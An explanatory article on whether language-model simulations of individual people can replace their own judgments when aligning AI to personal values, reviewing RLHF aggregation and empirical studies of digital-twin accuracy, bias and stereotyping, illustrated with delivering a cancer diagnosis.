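# Can simulated individuals substitute for asking people when AI is aligned to personal values?

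## What does it mean to replace a person with a simulation when aligning an AI?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend, prefer and regard as acceptable. Nobody can write all of that down as rules. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers, so developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) collect many of these judgments and train the models on them. Paid annotators can do the judging for a general-purpose assistant. An assistant fitted to one user's values needs that user's judgments, on more questions than anyone will answer. A rule meant to reflect a whole population's values needs answers from thousands of people.

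Several research groups propose having a language model answer in a person's place. A *simulated individual* is a language model set up to answer as a particular real person would, using data about that person. Versions built from a long record are also called *digital twins*.

Bad medical news is a good test case. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewed 20 people who had used chatbots after a recent diagnosis. One of them, a 42-year-old woman, uploaded a biopsy report she could not understand and learned from the chatbot that she had cancer, before she had made an appointment with her doctor. If a patient in her position had a report that pointed to a poor outlook, her assistant could start with the diagnosis and the survival odds, or it could say that the result is serious and leave out the numbers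 until she wants them. Patients disagree about which is better, so the assistant needs to know what this patient wants. In the interviews for *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer*, some patients wanted comprehensive explanations, others avoided detail to protect themselves, and one would continue chemotherapy only after hearing the odds that it would work.

### How judgments train a model, and what averaging does to them

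The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next they gather preference data, where each item contains a prompt, two candidate replies and somebody's choice between them. They use this data to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which predicts, as a single number, how good people would find a reply. Last, they generate many replies from the assistant, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Much of the change is in the assistant's manner. In Lambert's example, a user panicking about a presentation might get a brisk instruction to stop overthinking it or a warmer reply that suggests one quick practice run.

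Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose 100 annotators compare a blunt and a gentle way of telling the patient, and 60 choose the blunt one. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all 100 people were mildly inclined towards bluntness, each choosing it six times in ten, or 60 firmly wanted it and 40 would be hurt by it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Conflict can be noise, but it can also reflect an ambiguous question or a real difference in values, a point that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) takes from earlier work on annotation.

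The optimisation step widens the gap. In the idealised solution, the trained assistant gives a reply with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 10 and both replies start out equally likely, a 60–40 split among annotators in favour of the blunt reply produces an assistant that is blunt about 98% of the time. Many developers also reduce each pair to its majority choice before fitting anything, which removes the dissenting 40% from the data.

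The effect is different with more than two replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training on pooled judgments implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 100 people rank the patient's two replies and a third, hedged one. 45 rank them blunt, hedged, gentle; 35 rank them in the reverse order; and 20 put hedged first and split evenly on the other two. Hedged beats blunt 55 to 45 and gentle 65 to 35, so its Borda score is 0.60, against 0.50 for blunt and 0.40 for gentle. Hedged wins even though 80 of the 100 people ranked another reply first. Halpern and colleagues connect this to an old complaint that Borda favors bland options over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

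One response is a *personalised reward model*, which scores replies by how much a given user would probably like them. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, build one by recording who made each choice, then training a model to predict a user's next choice from a few past ones. This training requires many labelled choices from each of many users, which is expensive to collect from people. Lambert estimates that a single preference judgment costs a dollar or more from a person, sometimes over ten dollars, and less than a cent from a strong AI model. Singh and colleagues used language models to generate over a million preferences. At Lambert's prices, that many would cost at least a million dollars from people and less than ten thousand from AI. Even a company with the money to hire more annotators has only one person to ask about a particular patient's own values.

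A *preference oracle* is anything that an alignment procedure queries to learn which option a person prefers. The patient and a simulation of her are both preference oracles. *Synthetic feedback* is preference judgments from a model that replace human ones in training.

### How to build a simulated individual

To simulate a person, researchers put a text about them into the model's prompt, tell the model to answer as that person, and ask the question. The type of text varies, and *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared most of the options on the same 1,052 US adults.

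The least detailed simulation is a prompt containing only demographic facts. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) uses seven: country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. Two people who share all seven get the same simulation. This is probably close to useless for the patient. *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists* (Christianson, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) found few differences between age groups or stages of illness in how people wanted to hear a prognosis, and suggests that individual preferences may outweigh group patterns.

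A self-written persona is a little richer. In Park and colleagues' study, it was a short paragraph by each participant on their background and personality. A *persona* is any description given to a model so that it answers in character, and the person described need not exist. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) created 1,586 invented personas by sampling attributes from US census records, discarding inconsistent combinations with GPT-4's help, and adding personality scores, values and quirks. Invented personas are useful for testing whether a model can adapt to different users at all, but they are weak evidence about what real people want because there is no real person to check them against.

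Survey answers and interviews contain much more information about a person than demographics do. The survey-based simulations in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* use about 175 answers per person. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to experiences of arrest, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words each. Simulations built from interview and survey together matched 73% of participants' answers to a standard social survey, compared with 60% for simulations built from demographics. Participants matched 80% of their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later.

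Past choices are another source, and the one closest to what a reward model needs. Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two replies can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so ten choices separate at most 1,024. Their system can also use those choices to write a description of the user, such as "family-oriented", before it predicts anything. But past choices may not be relevant to a new question. The patient may have shown her assistant a hundred times that she likes short, direct emails, and we don't know whether that preference still applies when the subject is a tumour.

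The last option changes the model as well as the prompt. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model (continued its training) on other participants' records and those participants' answers to the same questions it would have to predict. This gave their best results on the social survey, but it required many real people to answer those questions first.

### Three jobs for the simulation

What counts as a good enough simulation depends on its job, and proposals in this area have at least three different ones in mind.

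The simulation may supply training feedback. For example, simulated patients choose between blunt and gentle replies thousands of times, and the assistant learns from their choices. The real patient takes no part in the training and only uses the finished assistant. The work of Singh and colleagues and of Castricato and colleagues falls into this category.

A simulation may also stand in for a person in a group decision, such as when a hospital asks a group of patients to agree on a default for how its assistant reports results. A simulation used this way is called a *digital representative*. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define representation as making an absent individual's preferences present through a proxy. They study small groups in which each member writes an opinion, a mediating model drafts a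 consensus statement, the members criticise it, and the model revises it. By their standard, a good representative need not reproduce the person's words, as long as the process leads to outcomes with the same expected value to the participants. A simulated patient who argues clumsily for reporting results gently could still meet this standard if the hospital adopts the same rule it would have adopted with the real patient.

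Finally, the simulation may act for her at the moment of choice. With the report on the screen, a model predicts which version she would pick, and the assistant goes ahead with it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, distinguishes a model that acts *for* a user, which succeeds if the user feels well served, from one that stands in *as* the user, which succeeds if it matches what the user would actually say. An agent that acts on predicted preferences has to do both. Its errors also don't average out. One wrong label among a million in a training set may do no harm, but a wrong guess here affects how one woman learns what the report says.

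The jobs also differ in whose preferences the simulation has to get right. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Wu and Bodhwani survey work that treats human disagreement as part of what a model should capture. Their main demand of the field is that any claim of success state whose preferences define it. In their constructed example, two equally large groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. Across the whole population, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the model matches the overall rate perfectly even though it is badly wrong about each group. If A means "tell me bluntly", a hospital's assistant could be blunt at exactly the right overall rate and still get most patients wrong. Success with one patient also doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement among all of them.

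### What asking provides

Doctors already face a version of this problem. Christianson and colleagues report that children's cancer specialists rarely ask families how they want to hear a prognosis and often infer it instead, sometimes incorrectly. Nearly all of the 85 patients, parents and oncologists they interviewed thought doctors should ask first. Asking does three things, and a simulation may do one of them without doing the others.

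Asking a patient can reveal that they want the diagnosis today and the odds later. Simulations are meant to predict such answers, and how well they do so is an empirical question.

Asking is also a check on the model. If the assistant predicts that she wants bluntness and she says otherwise, somebody learns that the prediction was wrong. The form of the question matters a good deal here. Fell had 12 people help to design agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy, and ten strongly agreed that their agent did a good job. When people and agents then answered fresh scenarios separately, agreement was mixed, and the agents never took the neutral option that some of the people chose. Approving of one's simulation is evidently a weaker test than answering new questions without seeing its answers. (Fell adds that views on unfamiliar topics shift, so even the fresh answers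 are not a fixed truth.)

The third thing is authority. If the patient says "not today", that settles the matter for today, even if a prediction that she would want to know is very confident, because the decision is hers. All of Fell's participants at first preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. People can also hand this authority over. One young patient told Christianson and colleagues that the doctor should not ask and should just say everything. The limits of this authority are also open to dispute, since most of the parents and oncologists in that study favoured telling families a prognosis they had not requested.

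Training feedback is needed mainly for the information it provides. A single annotator's label doesn't decide anything, and few annotators would claim that it should. Simulated labels still need to be checked against human ones because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while synthetic judgments are biased but not very noisy. Averaging many labels reduces the noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. A sample of real patients could provide the check without every patient answering every question. Authority matters earlier, when someone decides whose preferences the assistant will learn, and collecting more labels doesn't make that decision more legitimate.

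A group decision that binds people is different because they have a claim to have taken part in it or to have chosen who speaks for them. An accurate forecast of their votes does not meet that claim. Information and a check are enough if the hospital uses simulated patients only to rehearse a meeting or to compare ways of running one, which is among the uses Jarrett and colleagues propose.

At the moment of choice, the patient's assistant needs all three from the patient herself. She is present and could supply them by answering one short question, so the cost argument for using simulation in training mostly doesn't apply here. But a patient who is asked "do you want the details now?" already learns some of the news from the question. The families and doctors in Christianson's study recommended settling the matter ahead of time. An assistant could do the same by asking before it opens the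 report, when the question can't reveal what the report says.

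## How well do simulations predict a particular person's answers?

A simulated patient can supply information about the real one only if it predicts answers that she hasn't given yet. Researchers test this by leaving some of a real person's answers out of the prompt and counting how often the simulation reproduces them. The resulting percentage is hard to interpret on its own. If 90% of patients want the diagnosis before anything else, a program that outputs "diagnosis first" for everyone will be right 90% of the time without any information about individual patients. People also change their answers, so even a perfect record of what a patient said last month would fail to match some of her answers today.

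Three quantities help in judging how well simulations predict a person's answers. *Test-retest agreement* is how often people give the same answer when researchers ask them again later. The *modal-answer baseline* is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. *Person-level signal* is the part of a prediction that captures how a person differs from the average. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation, across people, between predicted and actual answers to a question.

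### Predicting survey answers

The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford University study by Park and colleagues, who collected their data in 2024. Their AI interviewer worked through 99 scripted questions from an existing sociological project and added about 82 follow-up questions of its own per person. Participants then took the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, along with a 44-item personality questionnaire and five economic games with real payouts. The retest covered everything except the interview. The November 2026 version of the study builds its main simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. (Three of the authors have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, though the data collection and first analyses came earlier.)

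To keep the answers out of the prompt, the team removed each target question from the survey data that the model received. They also dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions because the interview had asked nearly the same thing, such as whether the participant was born in the United States. Keeping those 27 would have raised the interview simulation's score by 2.9 percentage points.

On the remaining 150 questions, random guessing matches 35% of answers. The table gives the other results, with two ways of adjusting them.

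| Prediction method | Answers matched | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance from modal answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written persona | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 49% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model, interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
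| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

People usually quote scores divided by retest agreement. This adjustment reasonably allows for human inconsistency, but it gives 75% to a method that ignores the individual completely. A demographic simulation that scores 76% is therefore barely better than giving everyone the same answer, although the score makes it sound three quarters of the way to a copy of the person.

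The last column uses the modal answer as its baseline. For demographics the result is (60.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 5%, and for interview and survey together it is about 67%. This measure is more useful for personalisation because the modal answer is available without simulating anyone. A hospital could survey some patients once and set its assistant to the most popular option, so simulating an individual patient is worthwhile only for what it adds to that.

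The widely quoted figure of 85% comes from the study's 2024 version, which used interviews and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o. It is the simulations' accuracy divided by retest agreement, the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again. In the 2026 version, interview simulations with GPT-4o matched 65.6% of answers. That is 83% of retest agreement, but only 31% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to retest agreement. GPT-4o's demographic simulations matched 56.2% of answers, less than guessing the most common answer did.

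Another of the study's tests is even more relevant to personalisation. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also ran the model with no personal information to get a generic answer to each question. The combined interview-and-survey simulation agreed with the generic answer 64% of the time and with the participant 73% of the time. When it departed from the generic answer, it matched the participant in 67% of cases. So out of 100 answers, it departed from the generic answer on 36 and was right on about 24 of those. On about 15 of the other 64, it gave the generic answer although the participant had chosen something else. Overall, participants differed from the generic answer on roughly 42 answers in 100. These are the answers where personalising makes a difference, and the simulation got about 24 of them right, a little over half.

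Retest agreement is a benchmark that a good enough simulation could beat. If someone would say "yes" to a question on 80% of occasions and "no" on the rest, two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. The two-week gap between tests makes the benchmark harder to reach, because it is short enough for people to remember what they said. For 108 of 131 comparable questions, the participants' two-week consistency was higher than the reliability that earlier researchers had estimated from GSS panels with waves two years apart.

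### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Some of the improvement is close to looking up the answer in the transcript. Park and colleagues had a model label 200 of the transcripts for whether the participant had stated their answer to a GSS question, implied it, or done neither. Participants had stated 10.5% of the answers and stated or implied 41.4%. One participant said that they had been on disability for about 17 years, which settles whether they have a supervisor at work. Other inferences were looser, such as predicting a view on the death penalty from "I am very liberal or progressive". On questions where participants had done neither, interview simulations were still about five points more accurate than demographic ones, and Park and colleagues don't fully understand why.

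Simulations recover facts about a person's life better than they recover the person's values. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. On questions about facts and behaviour, interview simulations reached 0.46, against 0.63 for participants answering the same questions again. On social and moral attitudes, they reached only 0.27, against 0.62. Adding the survey answers raised the attitude score to 0.40. The interviews alone probably did poorly on attitudes because people rarely volunteered moral positions when talking about their lives. Only 1% of the answers to these questions were stated in the transcripts, and 24% were either stated or implied. For aligning an assistant to a person's values, the attitude scores are probably more relevant than the overall 72.8%, which includes many questions about work and family background.

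Longer interviews improve accuracy only modestly. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so roughly a fifth of the interview provides about three quarters of its advantage over demographics. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, which suggests that what participants say matters much more than how they say it.

The highest accuracy came from fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the target questions. The model scored 69.0% without this training, and 62.2% when it had the training but was given only the person's demographics. Learning how the population answers a question evidently helps little unless the model also has detailed information about the individual.

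### Personality and real money

The personality results look better than the survey results, but they may overstate how well the simulations predict individuals. For each participant, Park and colleagues correlated the five predicted trait scores (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with the five real ones. The average correlation was 0.86 for the combined simulations, 0.95 for the retest and 0.73 for the demographic simulations. This kind of correlation compares the relative levels of one person's traits. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a simulation that reproduces the average profile will get a high correlation for nearly everyone.

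Demographic simulations did no better than predicting the sample average for every participant, with both off by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale. The combined simulations were off by 0.47 and the retest by 0.30, so personal data closed about half of the gap between the demographic simulations and the retest. When each trait was compared across people separately, the interview simulations' correlation was 0.56, lower than the headline correlation, while participants' own two waves correlated at 0.86.

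In the economic games, detailed personal data hardly helped. In one game, the participant decides how to split $5 with a stranger. In another, four people each decide how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. Participants could earn a bonus from their choices. The average error was 0.27 for demographic simulations, 0.29 for the combined ones and 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone, compared with 0.21 for the retest. Across people, the combined simulations' choices correlated with the real ones at 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the demographic simulations and 0.44 for the retest.

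The interviews were little use here, which isn't surprising, because two hours of conversation about someone's life may show what they believe about generosity but not how much they will give away. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and the labelling model found some basis for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations therefore stayed near the model's default. The model put 50% of its money into the common pot with no personal information and 56% with the interview and survey, while real participants put in 74%.

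### Distortions in the whole sample

Simulations can match many individual answers and still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues tested for eight distortions reported in earlier research, and calculated how much of the gap between demographic simulations and real participants closed when they added the interview and survey.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real participants | Gap closed |
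|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a question's average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between simulated and real answer distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation that falls along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
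| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Shift towards the choice that earns the most in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction was 53.5%, or 69.3% for the fine-tuned model. None of the distortions disappeared from the combined simulations.

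In all three rows on correlations, the simulated people are too consistent. Many real people hold a conservative view on one subject and a liberal view on another. Fewer simulated people do, so the simulations are more likely to be wrong about someone whose opinions don't follow the usual pattern. The row on experiments shows a similar exaggeration. In one of the five experiments, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident. Participants who read the deliberate version were more likely to choose a task about assigning blame. This effect was about twice as large among the combined simulations as among real people, and about six times as large among the demographic ones.

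Not all of this comes from language models. The researchers also trained a conventional decision-tree model on the participants' survey answers and demographics. Its predictions had 85% of the real spread, and its correlations between questions were 1.45 times as strong as those in the real answers. Any method that outputs its single best guess will tend to choose common answers when it is uncertain, which makes people look more alike. The combined simulations' correlations were 1.74 times as strong as the real ones, so some of the excess seems to come from the language model. Group-level errors like these, which the Pew Research Center also found in 2026, matter most when simulations stand in for a population.

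The last row concerns *hyper-rationality*, the tendency of simulated people to reason better or know more than real ones. Personal data did not reduce it here, and other work has found it outside economic games. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gave simulations a classic test of whether an arbitrary number sways people's estimate of how many African countries there are. Simulations built with one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

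### The Columbia study

A second large study reaches a much less encouraging conclusion. It draws on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, which took each person about two and a half hours (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). More than half of the questions concern personality, and the rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, known biases in judgment and reactions to prices. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 further studies on about 1,800 of these people and on their digital twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a particular article and the likelihood of applying for a particular job. Many of the studies were new, so the model couldn't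 have seen their results in training.

The twin study measured accuracy differently from Park and colleagues. Instead of counting exact matches, it took the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided it by the width of the answer scale, and subtracted the result from 1. This gives credit for near misses, so a program can score well without distinguishing between people. Suppose 100 patients rate how much detail they want on a scale from 1 to 5, and 80 choose 3, ten choose 1 and ten choose 5. A program that predicts 3 for everyone has an average error of 0.4 on a scale four points wide, so its accuracy is 90%, but it is wrong about all 20 patients with strong preferences.

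Twins with the full data had an accuracy of 0.748, and twins with only demographics had 0.746, a difference well within chance. Using the same prompt for everyone, with no personal information, gave 0.734, and random answers gave 0.629. For comparison, the same panel's test-retest accuracy on an earlier set of tasks was 0.817.

The choice of adjustment matters here too. Dividing 0.748 by 0.817 gives 92%, the same as for the best prompted simulations in the Stanford study, but random answers would score 77% on this measure. Simulations given the full data cover about 17% of the distance from the no-information prompt to the retest, and those given demographics cover about 14%. The comparison with Stanford's 67% is rough, because the Columbia retest used different questions and a prompt without personal information isn't quite the same as a modal answer. Still, the two studies agree almost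 exactly on the popular measure but differ widely on the one that isolates what personal data adds.

Personal data did improve the correlation across people, from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197, but that is still small. If the answers follow a normal distribution and we pick two people at random, the twins put them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might predict 3 for both. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still one point off for each. Getting the order right could be enough to choose which patients a nurse should speak to first. It is less useful to an assistant that has to decide whether a particular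 patient wants enough detail to be told the odds.

The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the demographic simulations' answers (an average distance of 0.132) and to the answers from the prompt with no personal information (0.175) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252). Park and colleagues ran a version of this test and got the opposite result for their combined simulations (the 73% and 64% above), but their demographic simulations behaved like Columbia's twins.

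Other researchers have found the same combination of respectable accuracy and weak individual prediction. Zhang and Ma tested six models on Twin-2K-500's original tasks and got accuracies between 68% and 72%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as a particular Facebook user, based on that user's posts. The predictions were best for users with intermediate scores on a trait. For users with low or high scores, they often stayed near the centre of the scale, or did well at one end and badly at the other. Giving the model the user's posts didn't consistently beat giving it no text, and longer samples didn't reliably reduce the error.

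Di Cursi and colleagues used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so the size of the errors they found is probably out of date, but the measurement problem remains. In the Stanford study's economic games, the fine-tuned model achieved the lowest average error of any simulation, 0.24, by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

### Why the two studies differ

Stanford used a better model, but that doesn't seem to explain most of the difference. Columbia's main results come from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, and none of them beat the 0.232 correlation that GPT-4.1 reached with its randomness turned off. At Stanford, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the combined simulations from 68.3% to 72.8%, but it raised the demographic ones by almost as much. Adding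 personal data improved the results by 12.1 points with the old model and 12.4 with the new one. Better models seem to have improved guesses about a typical person more than the use of information about a specific one. However, neither team ran Opus 5.5 on Columbia's questions, so model quality could still account for part of the difference.

How closely the input relates to the answers being predicted seems to matter more. When Stanford's simulations predicted a person's view on premarital sex, the prompt could include the same person's view on sex between teenagers. Park and colleagues estimate that the other survey answers stated or implied 55% of the answers to be predicted. Columbia's twins used hundreds of answers about personality and reasoning to predict reactions to luxury brands or to hiring by algorithm. The closeness of the input could also explain why the Columbia study's correlations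 were higher for outcomes related to personality, which the input covers thoroughly, than for political ones, which it covers only through a few demographic questions.

Zhang and Ma tested this more directly by varying the information in the prompt. A subset of the data chosen for its relevance to the Big Five predicted those traits nearly as well as the full record, and sometimes better. Demographics alone did noticeably worse. In both of the big studies, conventional statistical models needed about 200 other people's answers to the target question to match the simulations.

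The studies also measured different kinds of answer. Most GSS questions concern settled opinions or facts, which people report fairly consistently, whereas many of Columbia's outcomes are reactions to a specific situation. Correlations across people allow a rough comparison. On GSS questions with ordered answers, Stanford's combined simulations reached 0.64, against 0.76 for the retest. Both figures estimate the correlation underlying coarse answer categories, so they run somewhat higher than ordinary correlations. In the economic games, the simulations reached 0.11. Columbia's 0.197 is much closer to the games result than to the GSS result.

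Some of the shortfall in the Columbia study may come from people answering inconsistently. The study didn't retest them on the 164 outcomes, so we don't know how consistent their answers were. If they were only as consistent as the game choices in the Stanford study, which had a retest correlation of 0.44, the standard correction for unreliable answers would raise the twins' correlation from 0.197 to about 0.30. That is still far below the Stanford results for attitudes.

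The choice between a blunt and a gentle account of a biopsy is more like Columbia's questions, because it is a reaction to a particular situation. An assistant's record of the patient probably covers emails, searches and errands but little about illness, so a longer record of the same kind may not help much. A few answers to closely related questions might help, such as whether she wanted the details of an earlier test result or whether she prefers her doctor to recommend a treatment rather than list the options.

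## Whose views do simulations get wrong, and do the errors cancel out in a crowd?

Simulations that are often wrong about individual patients might still help a hospital choose one default for all its patients, because the hospital only needs to know what share of them would choose the blunt version. If the simulations wrongly predict "blunt" for 20 patients and "gentle" for another 20, the predicted share is still correct.

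Errors cancel like this when they are independent of each other. A *shared error* is one that all the simulated individuals make in the same direction, and it doesn't cancel. If each simulated answer has a random error of typical size s and a shared error b, the average of n answers has a typical error of

√(b² + s²/n)

Adding simulations reduces random error but not the error caused by the model's bias. Suppose half of all patients want the blunt version, but the model's bias makes 62% of simulated patients choose it. The typical error is about 12.9 percentage points with 100 simulated patients and 12.0 with 10,000.

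The larger panel also looks more trustworthy than it is, because the usual margin of error reflects only random error. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give an example in which the true share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%. After about 18 simulated answers, the margin of error no longer includes the true share. They propose testing a model on questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated answers whose margin of error still includes the truth often enough. That number, adjusted for how much they widen the margins, estimates how many real people the model is worth.

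### Pew's simulated panel

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) summarises a direct test by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The researchers took three of their own surveys from January, March and April 2026, with nearly 300 questions in total, and built a digital twin for each panellist in the analysis, which included between 3,398 and 6,700 panellists per survey.

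The twins were based on much more than demographics. According to Pew Research Center, each prompt included the person's voting history, 71 other variables from a 2025 survey of political attitudes, and a short commentary by GPT-5.1 on what the profile implied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questionnaire one question at a time, with access to its earlier answers. The researchers weighted the twins to match the US population, as they do with real respondents.

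The simulated results differed from the real ones by 12.4 points on average. Sampling error in the real surveys probably accounts for at most about one point of that difference.

For comparison, suppose a pollster asks n randomly chosen people a question on which the public splits 50–50, and everyone answers. The pollster's result will be off by about 0.4/√n on average, which is 12.6 points for ten people and 12.0 for eleven. So on a question like this, a panel of thousands of twins is about as accurate as ten or eleven real people. If the true share is 20%, about seven people are enough to match it. Running more twins would barely help, since with thousands of them the random part of the error is already tiny. (The 12.4 points are an average, and on some questions the twins were almost exactly right.)

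The test may understate how well simulation can perform, for two reasons. Pew notes that asking a model directly for the percentage of people who hold a view is generally more accurate than adding up simulated individuals, but the researchers used twins to see where the errors arise. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.6.

### Who the twins got wrong

Pew Research Center found an average error of 16.1 points for Republicans (including people who lean Republican), 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 12.5 for white adults. Real survey results are noisier for small groups, but that explains little of the difference. Even with only 300 real respondents, sampling noise would raise a 12.4-point error to less than 13.

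The size of the errors on particular questions is more striking than the averages.

| Group and view | Twins | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 97% | 42% |
| Hispanic adults who think it extremely important that schools teach Spanish | 72% | 32% |
| Democrats who think billion-dollar personal fortunes are bad for the country | 86% | 45% |
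| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 95% | 58% |
| Republicans who approve of the US strikes on Iran | 93% | 67% |
| Democrats who think the war will leave Iranians worse off | 94% | 56% |

The first two rows show stereotyping. Hispanic adults are more likely than others to follow the World Cup, by 42% to 25%, but among the twins the gap was 97% to 22%. The model evidently treated ethnicity as almost decisive. It treated party similarly in the other four rows, turning common views into nearly unanimous ones.

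Some errors cancel in the total, so national figures can understate how badly the twins represent a party. The twins' error was larger among both Republicans (16.1 points) and Democrats (13.6) than among the public as a whole (12.4), because their errors for the two parties were often in opposite directions. For example, on whether the US was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran, the twins were 29 points too high for Republicans and 9 too low for Democrats, but only 10 points off nationally.

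Many less common answers disappeared altogether. Pew Research Center reports that 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened among the real panellists. Asked whether the US or China gains more from their trade, 98% of twins picked China, compared with 42% of real people. Across opinion questions that offered "not sure", twins chose it 4% of the time and real people 16%, although Pew Research Center had told the model that it was realistic not to know things.

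The twins' opinions were also out of date. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' approval was 46% both times. Pew Research Center had last measured approval that high in early 2025, at the start of Trump's term. Nearly all of the error came from the Republicans' twins, whose approval stayed at 88% while real Republicans' approval had fallen to 69% by April.

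### Adding a second model

All of Pew's twins ran on the same model, so they would naturally share its assumptions. Using several models might help if their errors differ.

Pew repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1, which had an average error of 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus 4.6. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) shows that the two models often erred in opposite directions. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% of the GPT twins and 46% of the Opus twins. The average of the two models, 67%, is almost right. But 84% of these voters approved of him either strongly or mildly, and both models overestimated this figure, at 97% and 99%, so averaging them still leaves an error of 14 points.

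GPT-5.1 generally chose answers near the ends of a scale, while Opus 4.6 generally chose answers near the middle. Combining models may therefore correct errors in how strongly a simulated panel appears to hold its views, but not errors in what those views are.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether models make the same errors. Six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, answered 60 survey questions as randomly chosen residents of 12 countries. All six shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so averaging their answers would leave about three quarters of a single model's typical error (√0.58 ≈ 0.76). The prompts named only a country, so richer profiles might produce a different figure.

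Zerhoudi also tested whether disagreement between models could warn researchers about bad estimates. It was a useful warning, but estimates on which the models agreed more closely were still often wrong. The test used estimates of differences between pairs of countries, and counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly more than ten points off. Of the estimates that the data could settle, 64% were wrong. Setting aside the fifth of all estimates on which the models disagreed most lowered this to 55%.

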